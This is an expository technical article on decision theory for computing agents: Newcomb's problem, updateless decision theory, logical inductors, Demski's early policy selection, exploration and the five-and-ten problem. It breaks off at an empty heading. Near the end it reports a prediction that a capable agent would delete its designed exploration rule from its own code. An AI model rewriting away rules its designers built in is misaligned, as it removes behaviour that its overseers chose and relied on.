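# Policy selection with logical inductors and the choice of how early to commit

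## Choosing policies, and being uncertain about mathematics

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what each option will lead to. Most of it deals with uncertainty about facts the agent has not observed. An agent that has to compute its beliefs can also be uncertain because it has all the relevant facts but has not yet worked out what they imply. Abram Demski proposed policy selection with logical inductors in 2017 as a way for such agents to choose. The agent uses the beliefs it has after a little computation to choose a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation it might meet. The policy may then use the better beliefs that come with more computation. The proposal combines updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, with the logical inductor, an algorithm from 2016 that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements.

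### Newcomb's problem

Introductions to the subject usually start with a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record studied the agent and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. The contents are fixed by the time the agent chooses.

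An agent that follows evidential decision theory values each action by the payoff it would expect if it learned that it takes that action. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever way the agent chooses, then taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore takes one box, and it would do the same for any predictor accuracy above 50.05%.

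Under causal decision theory, the agent considers only what its action causes. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe the standard way to make this exact. The agent represents the situation as a graph of causes and effects, cuts every link leading into the node for its own action, sets that node to the action it is evaluating, and traces the consequences forward. In Newcomb's problem, setting the action doesn't change the prediction. If q is the probability that the opaque box is full, taking only that box is worth $1,000,000q and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, so the causal agent takes both, and it almost always finds the opaque box empty.

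A similar thing happens without any predictor in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. If the other program cooperates with probability p, the expected payoff is 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting. A causal agent therefore defects, as does its copy, and each gets 1 instead of the 2 they could have had by cooperating. The calculation gives weight to the two copies acting differently, which is logically impossible.

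Many decision theorists accept this and still think defecting (or taking both boxes) is rational, because the agent does better by one point (or $1,000) whatever the other party has done. Soares and Fallenstein concede that someone who could change one program after the copying should make it defect, but they hold that someone writing the program that both copies will run should make it cooperate. So the answer depends largely on whether decision theory is supposed to assess an act with everything else held fixed or the procedure that produces the act.

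Evidential decision theory also has trouble with actions the agent expects not to take. If the agent is certain it will not take an action, that action's evidential value is undefined, because it depends on probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero. If the agent is only nearly certain, it can undervalue the action. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that will take its best action only if cosmic rays scramble its circuits. Conditional on taking that action, the agent has been damaged, so the action looks worse than it is.

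### Updateless decision theory

Blackmail shows most clearly why one might choose a policy instead of an action. In a case from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher can perfectly predict the behaviour of a wealthy trading program. The researcher has a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the program pays $100 million within a day, and releases it only when confident of payment. Once the virus is out, a causal agent pays, because paying loses $100 million and refusing loses at least $150 million. The researcher releases the virus because they predict this. A program that would refuse never receives the demand. Even a causal agent, if asked in advance what sort of program to build, would choose one that refuses.

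An agent that selects policies picks the best map from observations to actions, then takes the action that the map assigns to its observation. Soares and Fallenstein argue that this can only help, because such an agent can always choose a policy that mimics case-by-case choice, whereas an agent that chooses case by case cannot in general mimic the best policy. The argument is sound, but "help" here means an improvement on average, judged by the beliefs the agent held before it observed anything. Once the agent has seen an unwelcome observation, following the best policy may leave it worse off.

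"Updateless" is the name for this kind of choice, because the agent ranks its options by a prior probability distribution, one that it has not updated on what it saw. Dai's theory has two versions. In UDT 1.0, an agent that receives observation o considers each action a in turn and asks how well things would go, on average under the prior, if its program gave output a on input o. It then outputs the best a. In UDT 1.1 the agent chooses the whole map at once:

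π* = the policy π that maximises Σ_w P(w) · U(w, π)

Here w ranges over possible worlds, P(w) is the prior probability of w, and U(w, π) is the utility the agent gets in w if its program follows π.

UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 behave differently when the right action on one observation depends on what the program does on another. Suppose someone copies the agent, shows one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2, and pays $10 if they press different buttons, A and B. Under UDT 1.0, the copy that sees 1 must work out whether A or B is better on input 1. That depends on what the program does on input 2, which is a separate calculation of the same kind, so both copies may settle on A. Under UDT 1.1, each copy compares the four possible maps from numbers to buttons. Two of them earn the $10, and a fixed rule breaks the tie in the same way for both copies, so they press different buttons. The drawback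 is the size of the search, since k actions and m possible observations give k^m maps.

Selecting policies is only half of the theory. Soares and Fallenstein ask what a causal agent would do if it could rewrite its own code at some time t. It would commit to whatever policy looks best by a causal calculation made at t. It would then do well against predictors who examine it after t, but as badly as before against a predictor who copied its original code before t, because the causal graph has no arrow from the rewrite to the earlier copy. The time of commitment therefore determines which predictors the commitment can influence.

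Dai's other idea removes this dependence on the date. The agent treats its choice as fixing the output of its algorithm everywhere that algorithm runs, including in a predictor's earlier calculation, so in Newcomb's problem choosing one box goes together with that box being full. This requires an account of what would be true if an algorithm gave an output it does not give. Soares and Fallenstein call such suppositions logical counterfactuals, and in 2014 they knew of no satisfactory formal treatment.

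### Thinking longer is a kind of updating

If we set that difficulty aside and suppose that the agent knows all of mathematics, the definition of UDT 1.1 has a clear meaning. The agent knows every value U(w, π) at once, and the sum for each policy is a definite number. The agent can learn only by observing the world, so "the beliefs held before updating" refers to exactly one set of beliefs, the prior.

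Standard probability theory assumes an agent like this. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) give a short proof in *Logical Induction*. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and suppose it is true. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, because any statement implies a true one. By the laws of probability, a statement can't be more probable than something it implies, so a perfect Bayesian reasoner must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if it hasn't calculated any digits of π.

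A real program that has not yet done the calculation cannot comply. Its uncertainty about φ is logical, meaning that computation alone would settle it. Uncertainty about a hidden coin toss is empirical, and no amount of computation will remove it.

The phrase "before updating" is unclear for a program of this kind, because working out the sum for even one policy takes computation, and the program's estimates change as it computes. Suppose that some payoff depends on whether the 87,653rd digit is even. An agent that calculates the digit before ranking its policies has observed nothing outside itself, but it has updated by thinking and so lost the ignorance that an updateless choice was supposed to preserve. Dai's definition does not settle whether the agent should have treated the digit as an observation for the policy to respond to or as part of the knowledge it uses to rank policies. The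 agent cannot avoid this question by refusing to use the results of any computation, because then it could not rank policies.

### A market in mathematical sentences

A more exact account requires a model of beliefs that improve with computation. One such model is the logical inductor, which Garrabrant and colleagues build as a market.

The market's source of truth is a deductive process, a program that outputs a growing list of proved sentences. At step n the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Each sentence φ has a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price after n steps, P_n(φ), serves as the probability of φ. Market stage n is the complete set of prices P_n.

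The traders are also programs, and at each stage a trader produces a strategy, which sets how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell as a function of the prices so far. A trader is efficient if it produces its strategy for stage n in time polynomial in n.

Suppose such a market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader bought one share at every stage. Until the sentence is proved, the trader could in principle lose everything it has spent. After that, each share is certainly worth $1, and the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a stage without end. In general, Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings in every world that the theorems proved so far have not ruled out. The trader exploits the market if those valuations, taken over all stages, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

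A trader can profit without knowing which sentences are true. Let φ and ψ be sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute, but suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ". A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. Once "φ or ψ" appears on the list, the shares are together worth at least $10 in every remaining world. To prevent traders from making unlimited profits this way, prices must be consistent with the logical relations between sentences long before anyone settles the sentences themselves.

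The one restriction on strategies is that they must vary continuously with prices. If they could change abruptly, no price would balance buying and selling for a sentence such as "the price of this sentence at stage n is below 50 cents". Traders would buy below 50 cents, where the share is certain to pay, and sell at 50 cents or above, where it is worthless. With continuous strategies, there is always a price at which trading stops. For a sequence of such sentences, one for each stage, the prices approach 50 cents so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side they fall on.

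Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm lists all efficient traders, includes more of them at each stage, caps what each can lose, and combines them into one large trader, giving exponentially less weight to those later on the list. At stage n, it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. The combined trader's total gains therefore stay below $1. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so none can.

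One example is a share in the sentence "the digit of π at position N is a 7", with N so large that the deductive process will not reach it until stage 1,000,000. The prices and stage numbers in this example are invented.

At stage 20 the price is 40 cents. This figure is arbitrary, because no trader with any weight has yet found a pattern in the digits of π. But there are many similar sentences about other digits, and those about earlier digits are settled sooner. A simple trader sells "is a 7" shares whenever they cost much more than 10 cents, keeping only a limited number of unsettled shares open at a time. For each share it sells at 40 cents, it pays out 10 cents on average, so it would keep profiting for as long as the overpricing continued. By stage 500 this trader and others like it have pushed the price of our share down to about 10 cents, and the prices of the shares for the ten possible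 digits add up to about $1.

The price stays roughly there as long as no efficient program can do better at guessing the digit. At stage 1,000,000 the deductive process establishes that the digit is a 7. Traders can now buy at any price below $1 without risk, so the price climbs to $1, perhaps with some delay. If the digit had been a 3, the price would have gone to zero. An agent that consulted the market at stage 500 would assign a one-in-ten chance to the digit being a 7. If it consulted the market somewhat after stage 1,000,000, it would treat the digit as known, although nothing in the outside world had changed.

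### What the criterion guarantees

Logical inductors have several properties that matter for decision-making, and Garrabrant and colleagues derive them all from the single requirement that no efficient trader exploits the market.

The price of each sentence φ converges to a limit P_∞(φ). If it kept swinging between below p − ε and above p + ε, a trader could gain at least 2ε on each swing by buying low and selling high. The limiting prices form a consistent probability distribution in which every theorem has probability 1.

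A logical inductor learns patterns before the proofs arrive, whereas a program that waits for proofs gets theorems right only once it has them. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. For each n, the sentence "on input n the output is 0, 1 or 2" can be proved by running the program to the end, which may take far more than n stages. The price of the nth sentence at stage n nevertheless approaches $1 as n grows. The theorem requires only that an efficient program can write the sentences down. This matters for an agent facing a predictor, because the agent may come to foresee the results of computations it has no time to run.

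An inductor also trusts its own later prices, in a precise sense. On average its present price for a sentence matches the price it expects at a later stage, so it never foresees a net change in one direction. And roughly,

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) is above p) is at least about p.

If the market learned that it would later price φ above 95 cents, it would price φ at about 95 cents or more now. (The exact theorem blurs the threshold slightly, which allows exceptions when φ is a paradoxical sentence about the later price.) This self-trust gives an early stage a reason to favour policies that consult later stages, but it concerns only the accuracy of later prices. If another agent is responding to the policy itself, the early stage may do better with a policy that ignores the later prices, even if it expects them to be more accurate.

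All of these guarantees are asymptotic, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to act on early beliefs. If you change every price at stage 23 of a logical inductor to zero, the result is still a logical inductor. The same is true for any finite number of stages, however badly the prices are set, because no trader can make unlimited profit from them.

No program can compute how long to wait for the price of every provable sentence to settle near $1. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any tolerance, and name a stage after which the price stays within that tolerance of $1 if the sentence is provable. One could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while also searching past the named stage for a price that is too low. One search must succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence converges to something below $1. But no such decision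 procedure exists for axioms strong enough to describe computer programs, so the program cannot exist. Conditional probabilities are also not guaranteed to be sensible when the condition is a mathematical falsehood, and an agent that asks what would follow if its own program gave a different output may well be conditioning on a falsehood of this kind.

Logical inductors have no exact counterpart to the prior in UDT. A Bayesian reasoner's beliefs at any time are its prior conditioned on what it has learned, so an updateless agent can still use that prior. In the construction of Garrabrant and colleagues, a logical inductor calculates its prices anew at stage n by balancing a larger set of traders against the whole price history, rather than by conditioning the stage 1 prices on the theorems proved since. The nearest thing to a prior is the list of weights on the traders, but those are weights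 on betting strategies, not probabilities of possible worlds.

An agent that wants to be updateless about mathematics has to choose its policy using the prices of some stage between the first and the limit. Stage 1 in that construction gives a nonzero price to only finitely many sentences, and conditioning such an early stage on later theorems can give nonsensical probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of an inductor that has not yet learned how "and" works and prices "φ and ψ" at 12 cents but ψ at 1 cent. Unless the result is capped, these prices imply that φ has a probability of 1,200% given ψ. The limit P_∞ is a proper probability distribution, but it already contains the answer to every question that a proof can settle, including every digit of π, so it leaves the agent no uncertainty about those questions to preserve.

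## How the agent selects a policy early and acts on it later

An agent built on a logical inductor has no prior to go back to, but it can choose its policy using prices from an early stage of the market. The idea of deliberately choosing early in a computation is older than logical inductors. Dai proposed a version called UDT2 in a message to a private mailing list on 25 January 2011, and later reposted it in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*.

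### UDT2: choosing a program and a time to stop thinking

Dai started with a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between two updateless agents, A and B. A must decide within 10^100 steps of computation, and B has vastly more. While working out the consequences of cooperating and of defecting, B is likely to simulate A and so prove what A does. B then treats A's move as fixed and defects.

Dai thought A should rewrite itself as a program K before choosing a move. K simulates the original A and B, and cooperates only if both become K within a time limit. If B proves that A has become K, it can also prove that A will defect unless B becomes K in time, so becoming K is B's best option.

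This changes updateless decision theory in two ways. The agent now chooses among programs it could become, rather than among maps from inputs to outputs as in UDT 1.1. It also has to treat its thinking time as part of the choice. A variant of Newcomb's problem that Dai sent to the list in April 2010 shows why this time matters. The predictor runs an exact simulation of the agent for 10^100 steps and predicts one-boxing only if the simulation takes one box by then. The agent gets 10^200 steps for free. If it uses 10^101 of them before taking one box, the simulation ends before the agent chooses, so the predictor does not predict one-boxing.

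To let the algorithm choose when to commit, Dai imagined an agent with a module that continuously refines its mathematical beliefs. At intervals, the agent interrupts the module, estimates the expected utility of turning into each program T now, and becomes the T with the highest. One of these programs runs the module for another period and then repeats the comparison, so the agent can always postpone.

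Dai admitted the precise formulation was unclear, and by the time of the repost he was no longer very happy with the idea. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* lists two public accounts of UDT2 from the years in between, a 2013 blog post by Vladimir Slepnev and a 2014 comment by Dai.

### A small budget for choosing

Scott Garrabrant, the first author of *Logical Induction*, arrived at a similar agent in 2016 by asking what it could mean not to update on computations. Garrabrant gave the part of the agent that chooses the policy a small, fixed computing budget. Anything that part can compute within the budget is background knowledge, and the result of any longer computation is an observation to which the policy may respond. Whether the 87,653rd digit of π is background knowledge or an observation therefore depends on the size of the budget.

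A policy of this kind is a table that lists an action for each way the long computations might turn out. A program can do those computations itself and then look up the action, so choosing a table is equivalent to choosing a program to run later with more resources. An agent that gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself is therefore already updateless in this sense, because its later self runs a program that its earlier self picked before doing the long computations. This does not determine which decision theory the earlier self uses to rank the programs.

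Dai replied in November 2016 that this was the obvious next step for updateless decision theory and close to UDT2, but that the budget is hard to set. The probabilities are noisy and the choice may be terrible if the budget is too small, but a budget that is too large means the agent has already updated on facts it needed to be ignorant of. Garrabrant had no rule for setting it either. The plan was to leave the stage of the logical inductor as a free parameter and look for theorems that hold when the parameter is high enough and the problem is far enough along in a sequence.

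Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) gives two reasons why the inductor alone was not enough. First, an agent gets no evidence about options it never takes, and exploring single actions only shows it what happens when it acts unpredictably. Second, it lacks a prior from which to choose a policy. Garrabrant illustrates this with a secret bit b, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which the agent knows and a powerful predictor does not. The agent takes either 5 or 10. If b is 1, it also gets a large reward, provided the predictor expects the agent would have taken the 5 had b been 0.

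An agent that chooses after learning b always takes the 10. When b is 0, there is no reward, and when b is 1, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done if b had been 0. It therefore never gets the reward, and before learning b it would have wanted to commit to a different rule.

Demski first tried to get around the second obstacle by assuming the first was solved. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (May 2017) builds a substitute for updatelessness by assuming a trustworthy axiom system for what an agent would have earned under another strategy, though nobody had such a system.

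Demski's *Predictable Exploration* (October 2017) starts instead from exploration. To learn what happens when others can predict its behaviour, an agent should explore in a way that others can predict. This creates two problems. If the agent's own market can also predict the exploration, the market's estimates for the options the agent is not about to take are no longer reliable. And an agent that predictably cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma mostly learns that others exploit it.

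Demski addresses the second difficulty by exploring over policies, which can make cooperation depend on what the other player is likely to do. Demski addresses the first by using an earlier market stage to make the decision. The agent can't predict the exploration from that stage, but other agents that run to the later stage can. Deciding early would by itself make the agent less intelligent, but choosing a policy early still lets the action depend on the later prices. Demski called the result a "hackish version of logical updatelessness".

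### The algorithm

The formulas appear in Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (December 2017). The agent faces a sequence of separate decision problems numbered n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and tries to do well in each one taken alone. U(n) is its utility in problem n, and A(n) is its action there. Π_n is a finite set of policies, each of which is a program that takes a complete market stage as input and outputs an action. The function f grows much more slowly than n; Demski suggests the logarithm as an example. Then:

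m = f(n)

best_n = the policy p in Π_n that maximises E_m[U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p]

policy_n = a random member of Π_n if exploration_n is true, and otherwise best_n

A(n) = policy_n(P_n)

The first line fixes the selection stage. If f is the base-2 logarithm rounded down, then for problem 1,500,000 the selection stage is 20.

In the second line the agent ranks policies by the prices of stage 20. E_m stands for the expectation at stage m, which Garrabrant and colleagues define for quantities between 0 and 1 (so utilities need rescaling):

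E_m(X) = (1/m) · [P_m("X > 0") + P_m("X > 1/m") + … + P_m("X > (m−1)/m")]

At stage 4, for example, prices of 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 for "X > 0", "X > 1/4", "X > 1/2" and "X > 3/4" give an expectation of 2.6/4 = 0.65. To calculate a conditional expectation, the agent replaces each price with the price of the sentence and the condition together, divided by the price of the condition. This applies the evidential calculation from Newcomb's problem to policies. It needs no separate theory of what would be true if the program were different, because at stage m the market has not yet ruled out any of the policies.

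The third line occasionally replaces the best policy with a random one. In the fourth line, the agent computes the market up to stage n and runs the policy on those prices. Computing the early stage takes almost no extra work, since the known construction of a logical inductor computes each stage from all the earlier ones and so must compute stage 20 before stage 1,500,000 anyway. The choice is early in the sense that it depends only on the prices of stage 20, even if the agent has already computed later stages when it chooses.

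Garrabrant's secret bit illustrates how the lines work together. Let b be a mathematical fact that stage m prices at 50 cents and stage n has settled, with an illustrative reward of 20. The predictor runs the agent's policy on altered prices to find out what the agent would do if b were 0. The policy "always take the 10" is then worth 10. "Always take the 5" earns 5 when b is 0 and 25 when b is 1, an average of 15. "Take the 5 if P_n puts b at 0, and otherwise the 10" earns 5 or 30, an average of 17.5. The policy "take whichever action P_n rates higher" imitates the updateful agent and is worth 10. If stage m has these values roughly right, it selects the third policy, and the agent collects the reward whenever b is 1. When b is 0, the agent knows this from P_n and still takes the 5.

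### Why the formula says x and not n

The second line is the market's estimate of the utility of an unspecified problem x, given only that f(x) = m. With the base-2 logarithm rounded down, m = 20 covers all 1,048,576 problems from 2^20 to 2^21 − 1, so the agent uses the same ranking of policies for all of them.

Demski's reason is that n may be too large for stage m to assign sensible probabilities to sentences about it. Each stage in the known construction assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence that mentions n has to contain the digits of n. If f is the logarithm, this is not a severe problem, because the numbers in batch 20 are 21 binary digits long. If f is the logarithm of the logarithm, they are more than a million binary digits long. The condition "f(x) = 20 and policy(x) = p" is short in both cases.

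Demski argues that this vagueness does little harm, because the policy takes P_n as input and can look up sentences about the true n. The early stage might select "take the action with the highest expected utility in this problem, according to P_n", without knowing which problem that will be. But if problems in one batch need different treatment, the set of policies must include one that distinguishes them.

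Demski also assumes a stronger market than the usual one. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their framework doesn't require polynomial-time traders, and that a looser time limit gives a more capable inductor that takes longer to run. Demski allows exponential time, so that P_m has good beliefs about sentences whose length is proportional to the written length of m.

The assumption affects how early the selection stage really is. If exponential time means about 2^m steps at stage m, then a trader has about n steps at stage log₂ n. The early prices may then already reflect a fact that takes n steps to compute, in which case the agent is no longer ignorant of that fact when it chooses a policy. So whether a given f makes the selection early depends on the class of traders. The algorithm takes f as given, and how f should be chosen depends on the particular decision problem.

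The post also does not define a probability distribution for x over the problems in a batch. One could add x to the language as a new symbol whose value the axioms leave open. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that in the limit an inductor gives every statement it can't refute at least a minimum probability, which is larger for statements that a short program can generate. The statement "x = 2^20" would then have a higher guaranteed minimum than one naming a patternless number in the same batch, so the early stage might favour policies suited to problems with simple numbers. One could instead define x as the result of a pseudorandom draw from the batch, which would weight the problems about equally.

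### Exploring over policies

Exploration matters more in this algorithm than its small probability suggests. An inductor develops accurate beliefs about its own current prices, so at stage m it can largely predict which policy it will rank first. For any other policy p, the condition "policy(x) = p" gets its small probability only from exploration, so the estimate of p's value depends entirely on what would happen when the agent explores.

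The agent therefore needs a source of randomness that cannot be predicted at stage m. Demski makes one by diagonalising against the market, which means defining a sentence in terms of its own price so that the price cannot reveal whether the sentence is true. The earlier sentence "the price of this sentence at stage n is below 50 cents" is an example, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove their result for any threshold. With a threshold of 1 cent, the prices converge to 1 cent, and no efficient trader can find a bias in them.

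An agent that explores whenever the sentence is true will explore about 1% of the time. The theorem is slightly weaker than this, because the share of true sentences keeps returning arbitrarily close to 1% but need not settle there. The agent can use more sentences of the same kind to pick the random policy.

A predictor that computes P_m precisely enough can see which side of the threshold the price fell on, so it knows whether the agent is exploring and with which policy. It will respond to that policy just as it would if the agent had ranked it first. Demski wanted this in *Predictable Exploration* because the agent then learns what a policy is worth when others can see it. If the exploration sentence depends only on m, the agent explores on all 1,048,576 problems in batch 20 or on none of them.

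*Density Zero Exploration* (2017), which writes up an idea of Garrabrant's, addresses how rarely an agent can explore. A rich trader may bet that a good option has bad results. If the agent believes the prices and avoids the option, the bet never settles and the trader keeps the money. To bankrupt such a trader, the agent must explore infinitely often. The probability of exploring should also approach zero, so that the expected loss from exploring vanishes. Exploring with probability 2^(−n) at step n is too little, because the expected number of explorations over all time is only 1. Probability 1/n meets both requirements, since it approaches zero while the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

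Even exploring with probability 1/n at step n fails if the trader attacks only at selected steps, such as 2, 4, 8, 16, ..., where the probabilities again add up to just 1. To fix this, the agent can give every efficiently computable set of steps X a positive weight w(X), with the weights adding up to 1, and explore on the kth member of X with probability at least w(X)/k. The total exploration on each set is then infinite, while the total probability at step n still goes to zero. These schemes don't help if a single bad option can do permanent damage, because the agent will eventually try it.

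### Why the set of policies must grow slowly

A fixed set of policies might leave out the best one, so Π_n has to grow with n. If it grows too fast, most of its members at any given time may be new and have very inaccurate estimates, even though the estimate for each policy eventually improves. The agent picks the policy with the highest estimate, and in a large set that is likely to be one whose value the market has badly overestimated.

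Suppose every policy has a true value of 0.5, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, the highest of 10 estimates will be about 0.08 too high, and the highest of 1,000 will be about 0.16 too high.

Demski argues that traders will correct this as long as they can keep up with the set of policies. Suppose the winning policy is regularly overrated by δ. A trader can't always single out the winning policy when estimates are nearly tied, because its trades must vary continuously with prices. But it can bet that every policy whose estimate is within some ε of the highest is overrated, where ε is smaller than δ. Each bet is void unless the agent adopts that policy, so only the bet on the adopted policy counts, and the trader gains at least δ − ε on it on average. With δ = 0.16 and ε = 0.05, the average gain is at least 0.11 each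 time. A logical inductor does not allow a trader to keep making such gains forever, so the overrating must shrink.

This works only if a trader at stage m has time to go through the policies and ε shrinks as n increases. Demski did not calculate the permitted rate of growth, but thought it quite likely that some suitable rate exists.

Exploration also limits how fast the set of policies can grow. If the agent explores with probability 1/m at stage m and draws evenly from a set of m policies, each policy has a 1/m² chance of a random trial at that stage. The expected number of trials per policy is then less than 2 over all time, which is too few to bankrupt a trader who keeps betting against a good policy. If the set grows like the logarithm of m instead, the expected number of trials grows without bound, though extremely slowly.

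These arguments use theorems about logical inductors but do not prove a theorem about the agent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor's expectations become unbiased given good feedback. If the axioms determine each quantity in a sequence, and each value becomes computable before the next bet, the average gap between expectation and true value goes to zero.

Demski's formula doesn't obviously meet these conditions. If x is a symbol that the axioms leave open, they do not determine U(x), and bets on it never settle. Defining x by a pseudorandom draw would fix this, but the results would still have to arrive on time. Feedback about problem n comes only after the agent has acted at stage n, when the market is far beyond stage f(n). Demski's claim that policy selection converges to some behaviour in a given problem is a reasoned expectation about large n, and the slowness of f delays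 any convergence.

### How it differs from UDT2 and from choosing any successor

Demski said that the method, unlike UDT2, is precisely defined and only "mostly updateless", with f determining the degree. Demski did not expect it to solve any problem that UDT2 would get wrong.

The most visible difference is that a UDT2 agent decides when to commit as it thinks, whereas f fixes the moment in advance. Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) treats this difference as minor, because the selected policy may be to wait for a later stage and choose then. An agent that chooses late, though, can't return the choice to an earlier stage. An agent that chooses early will make good use of the option to wait only if the prices at that stage reflect how unreliable they are, and a logical inductor doesn't guarantee that at any particular stage.

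One can also add stages, so that P_f(f(n)) chooses how to use P_f(n), which chooses how to use P_n. Demski considers such a hierarchy in *Predictable Exploration* and notes that one still has to decide the earliest stage to trust with any power.

The method looks weaker when compared with Garrabrant's 2016 argument. If the early stage may choose any program, supplying P_n as input makes little difference, because the program could compute P_n itself, or other beliefs that the early stage prefers. The method would then amount to letting a weak agent pick its own stronger successor.

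Demski replies that the useful policies seem to be simple programs that rely on P_n for most of the computation. A policy can maximise expected utility in the ordinary updateful way just by comparing the expectations P_n gives for each action. It can cooperate about as often as the other player does by reading one price and using a self-referential sentence in place of a coin flip. An early stage can also evaluate such policies more easily, since it can't reason well about every possible function of a later market. Demski would have liked to limit the running time of policies and give them a structure that people can read, but the definition requires neither, so the early stage may select a program that nobody understands.

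## The five-and-ten problem: learning what untaken options are worth

An agent that ranks its options by expected payoff needs estimates for the options it does not take. The five-and-ten problem shows how these estimates can go wrong in a simple setting. The agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible, so it should take the $10.

The wiki entry *5-and-10* describes the mistake this way: I always pick the larger sum, so if I pick the $5, it must be the larger sum, and I should pick it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an exact version, in which an agent looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5 I get x, and if I take the 10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

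Let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". If the agent found a proof of S, it would take the $5. Both halves of S would then be true, the second because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can therefore prove that if S has a proof, S is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. So, given enough time, the agent finds a proof of S and takes the $5. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the proof is valid. A little doubt may not help either, since an agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can often reason the same way on the assumption that it does.

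### A trader that never loses

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant showed that an agent can fail in the same way when it relies on a logical inductor instead of proofs. The agent's utility is a tenth of the amount it takes, so 0.5 for the 5 and 1 for the 10. In problem n, it takes the 5 if E_n[U | A = 5] is higher than E_n[U | A = 10], and the 10 otherwise. Garrabrant described a logical inductor that makes this agent settle on the 5 forever.

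The inductor resembles the standard construction, except that one trader starts with most of the money. This trader uses conditional bets to keep the expected utility of taking the 5 at about 0.5, which is right, and that of taking the 10 at about 0, which is far too low. The agent therefore takes the 5, and every bet about what happens if it takes the 10 is void.

Such a bet is a combination of ordinary shares. Suppose a share in "the agent takes the 10" costs 2 cents and a share in "the agent takes the 10 and earns more than 0.5" costs 1 cent. The trader sells two of the 1-cent shares and spends the proceeds on one 2-cent share. If the agent takes the 5, all three shares are worthless and the trader breaks even. If the agent takes the 10, it earns 1, so the trader collects $1 on the share it bought and owes $2 on the two it sold. The trader would then lose $1, but the agent never takes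 the 10. Meanwhile, the trader's sales push the price of the 1-cent share towards zero, and the expected utility of taking the 10 falls with it.

A better-informed trader could bet the other way, but its bets would be void too, so it would never earn enough to move the price. Because no trader makes unlimited profits, the market still counts as a logical inductor.

This rules out a theorem that the agent always learns to take the 10, but it does not show that a typical inductor would fail. In the comments on Garrabrant's post, Sam Eisenstat said the detailed behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse, so researchers often assume a rich, hostile trader as a worst case. He added that this example is easy to repair. The link between taking the 10 and earning 1 is simple to prove, so an inductor that immediately gave proved statements probability 1 and kept its prices logically consistent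 would get it right. The trader is a more serious problem when the agent has to learn the consequences of its actions from experience because it can't prove them.

Another commenter suggested funding extra traders so that the market would always give each action at least a small probability. Eisenstat replied that this would not cost the rich trader anything, because it loses money only if the agent takes the 10.

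### Taking each option now and then

Garrabrant's repair is to make the agent do whatever it is too sure it won't do. For a small number ε, the rule is:

if P_n("A(n) = 5") < ε, take the 5

if P_n("A(n) = 10") < ε, take the 10

otherwise, take the action with the higher conditional expectation

Suppose ε is 1% and the rich trader has so far kept the agent taking the 5. Like the exploration sentences in early policy selection, the sentence "the agent takes the 10" is then true whenever its own price is below a cent. So the agent takes the 10 in roughly one problem in a hundred, and no efficient trader can predict which. Each time, the rich trader's bets are settled and it loses money. Once it has lost enough, other traders raise the expected utility of taking the 10 to 1, and the agent switches to the 10, taking the 5 only when it explores.

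The agent's own market must not be able to predict when the agent will explore. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if the agent knew it was about to explore, it could treat exploration as a separate case. It might learn that taking the 10 pays well when it explores, but still believe that taking the 10 pays nothing otherwise.

With ε at 1%, exploration lowers the agent's average in this problem only from 1 to about 0.995, but in other problems it could be ruinous. *Musings on Exploration* (2018) lists some actions that no agent should try even once, such as launching a nuclear arsenal or overwriting its own code with random bits. The post predicts that a capable agent would delete the exploration rule from its own program to avoid such dangers.

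One commenter replied that an agent learns mostly from the exploration of similar but simpler agents, which it can simulate, so any single agent runs only a small risk. This helps with one-off decisions, but it doesn't reduce the total amount of exploration. Taking questions after the talk *What Would I Do?* (2020), Garrabrant agreed with an audience member that the rule was "awful", but said exploration seemed the best tool available for this kind of problem.

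### When the payoff depends on a prediction

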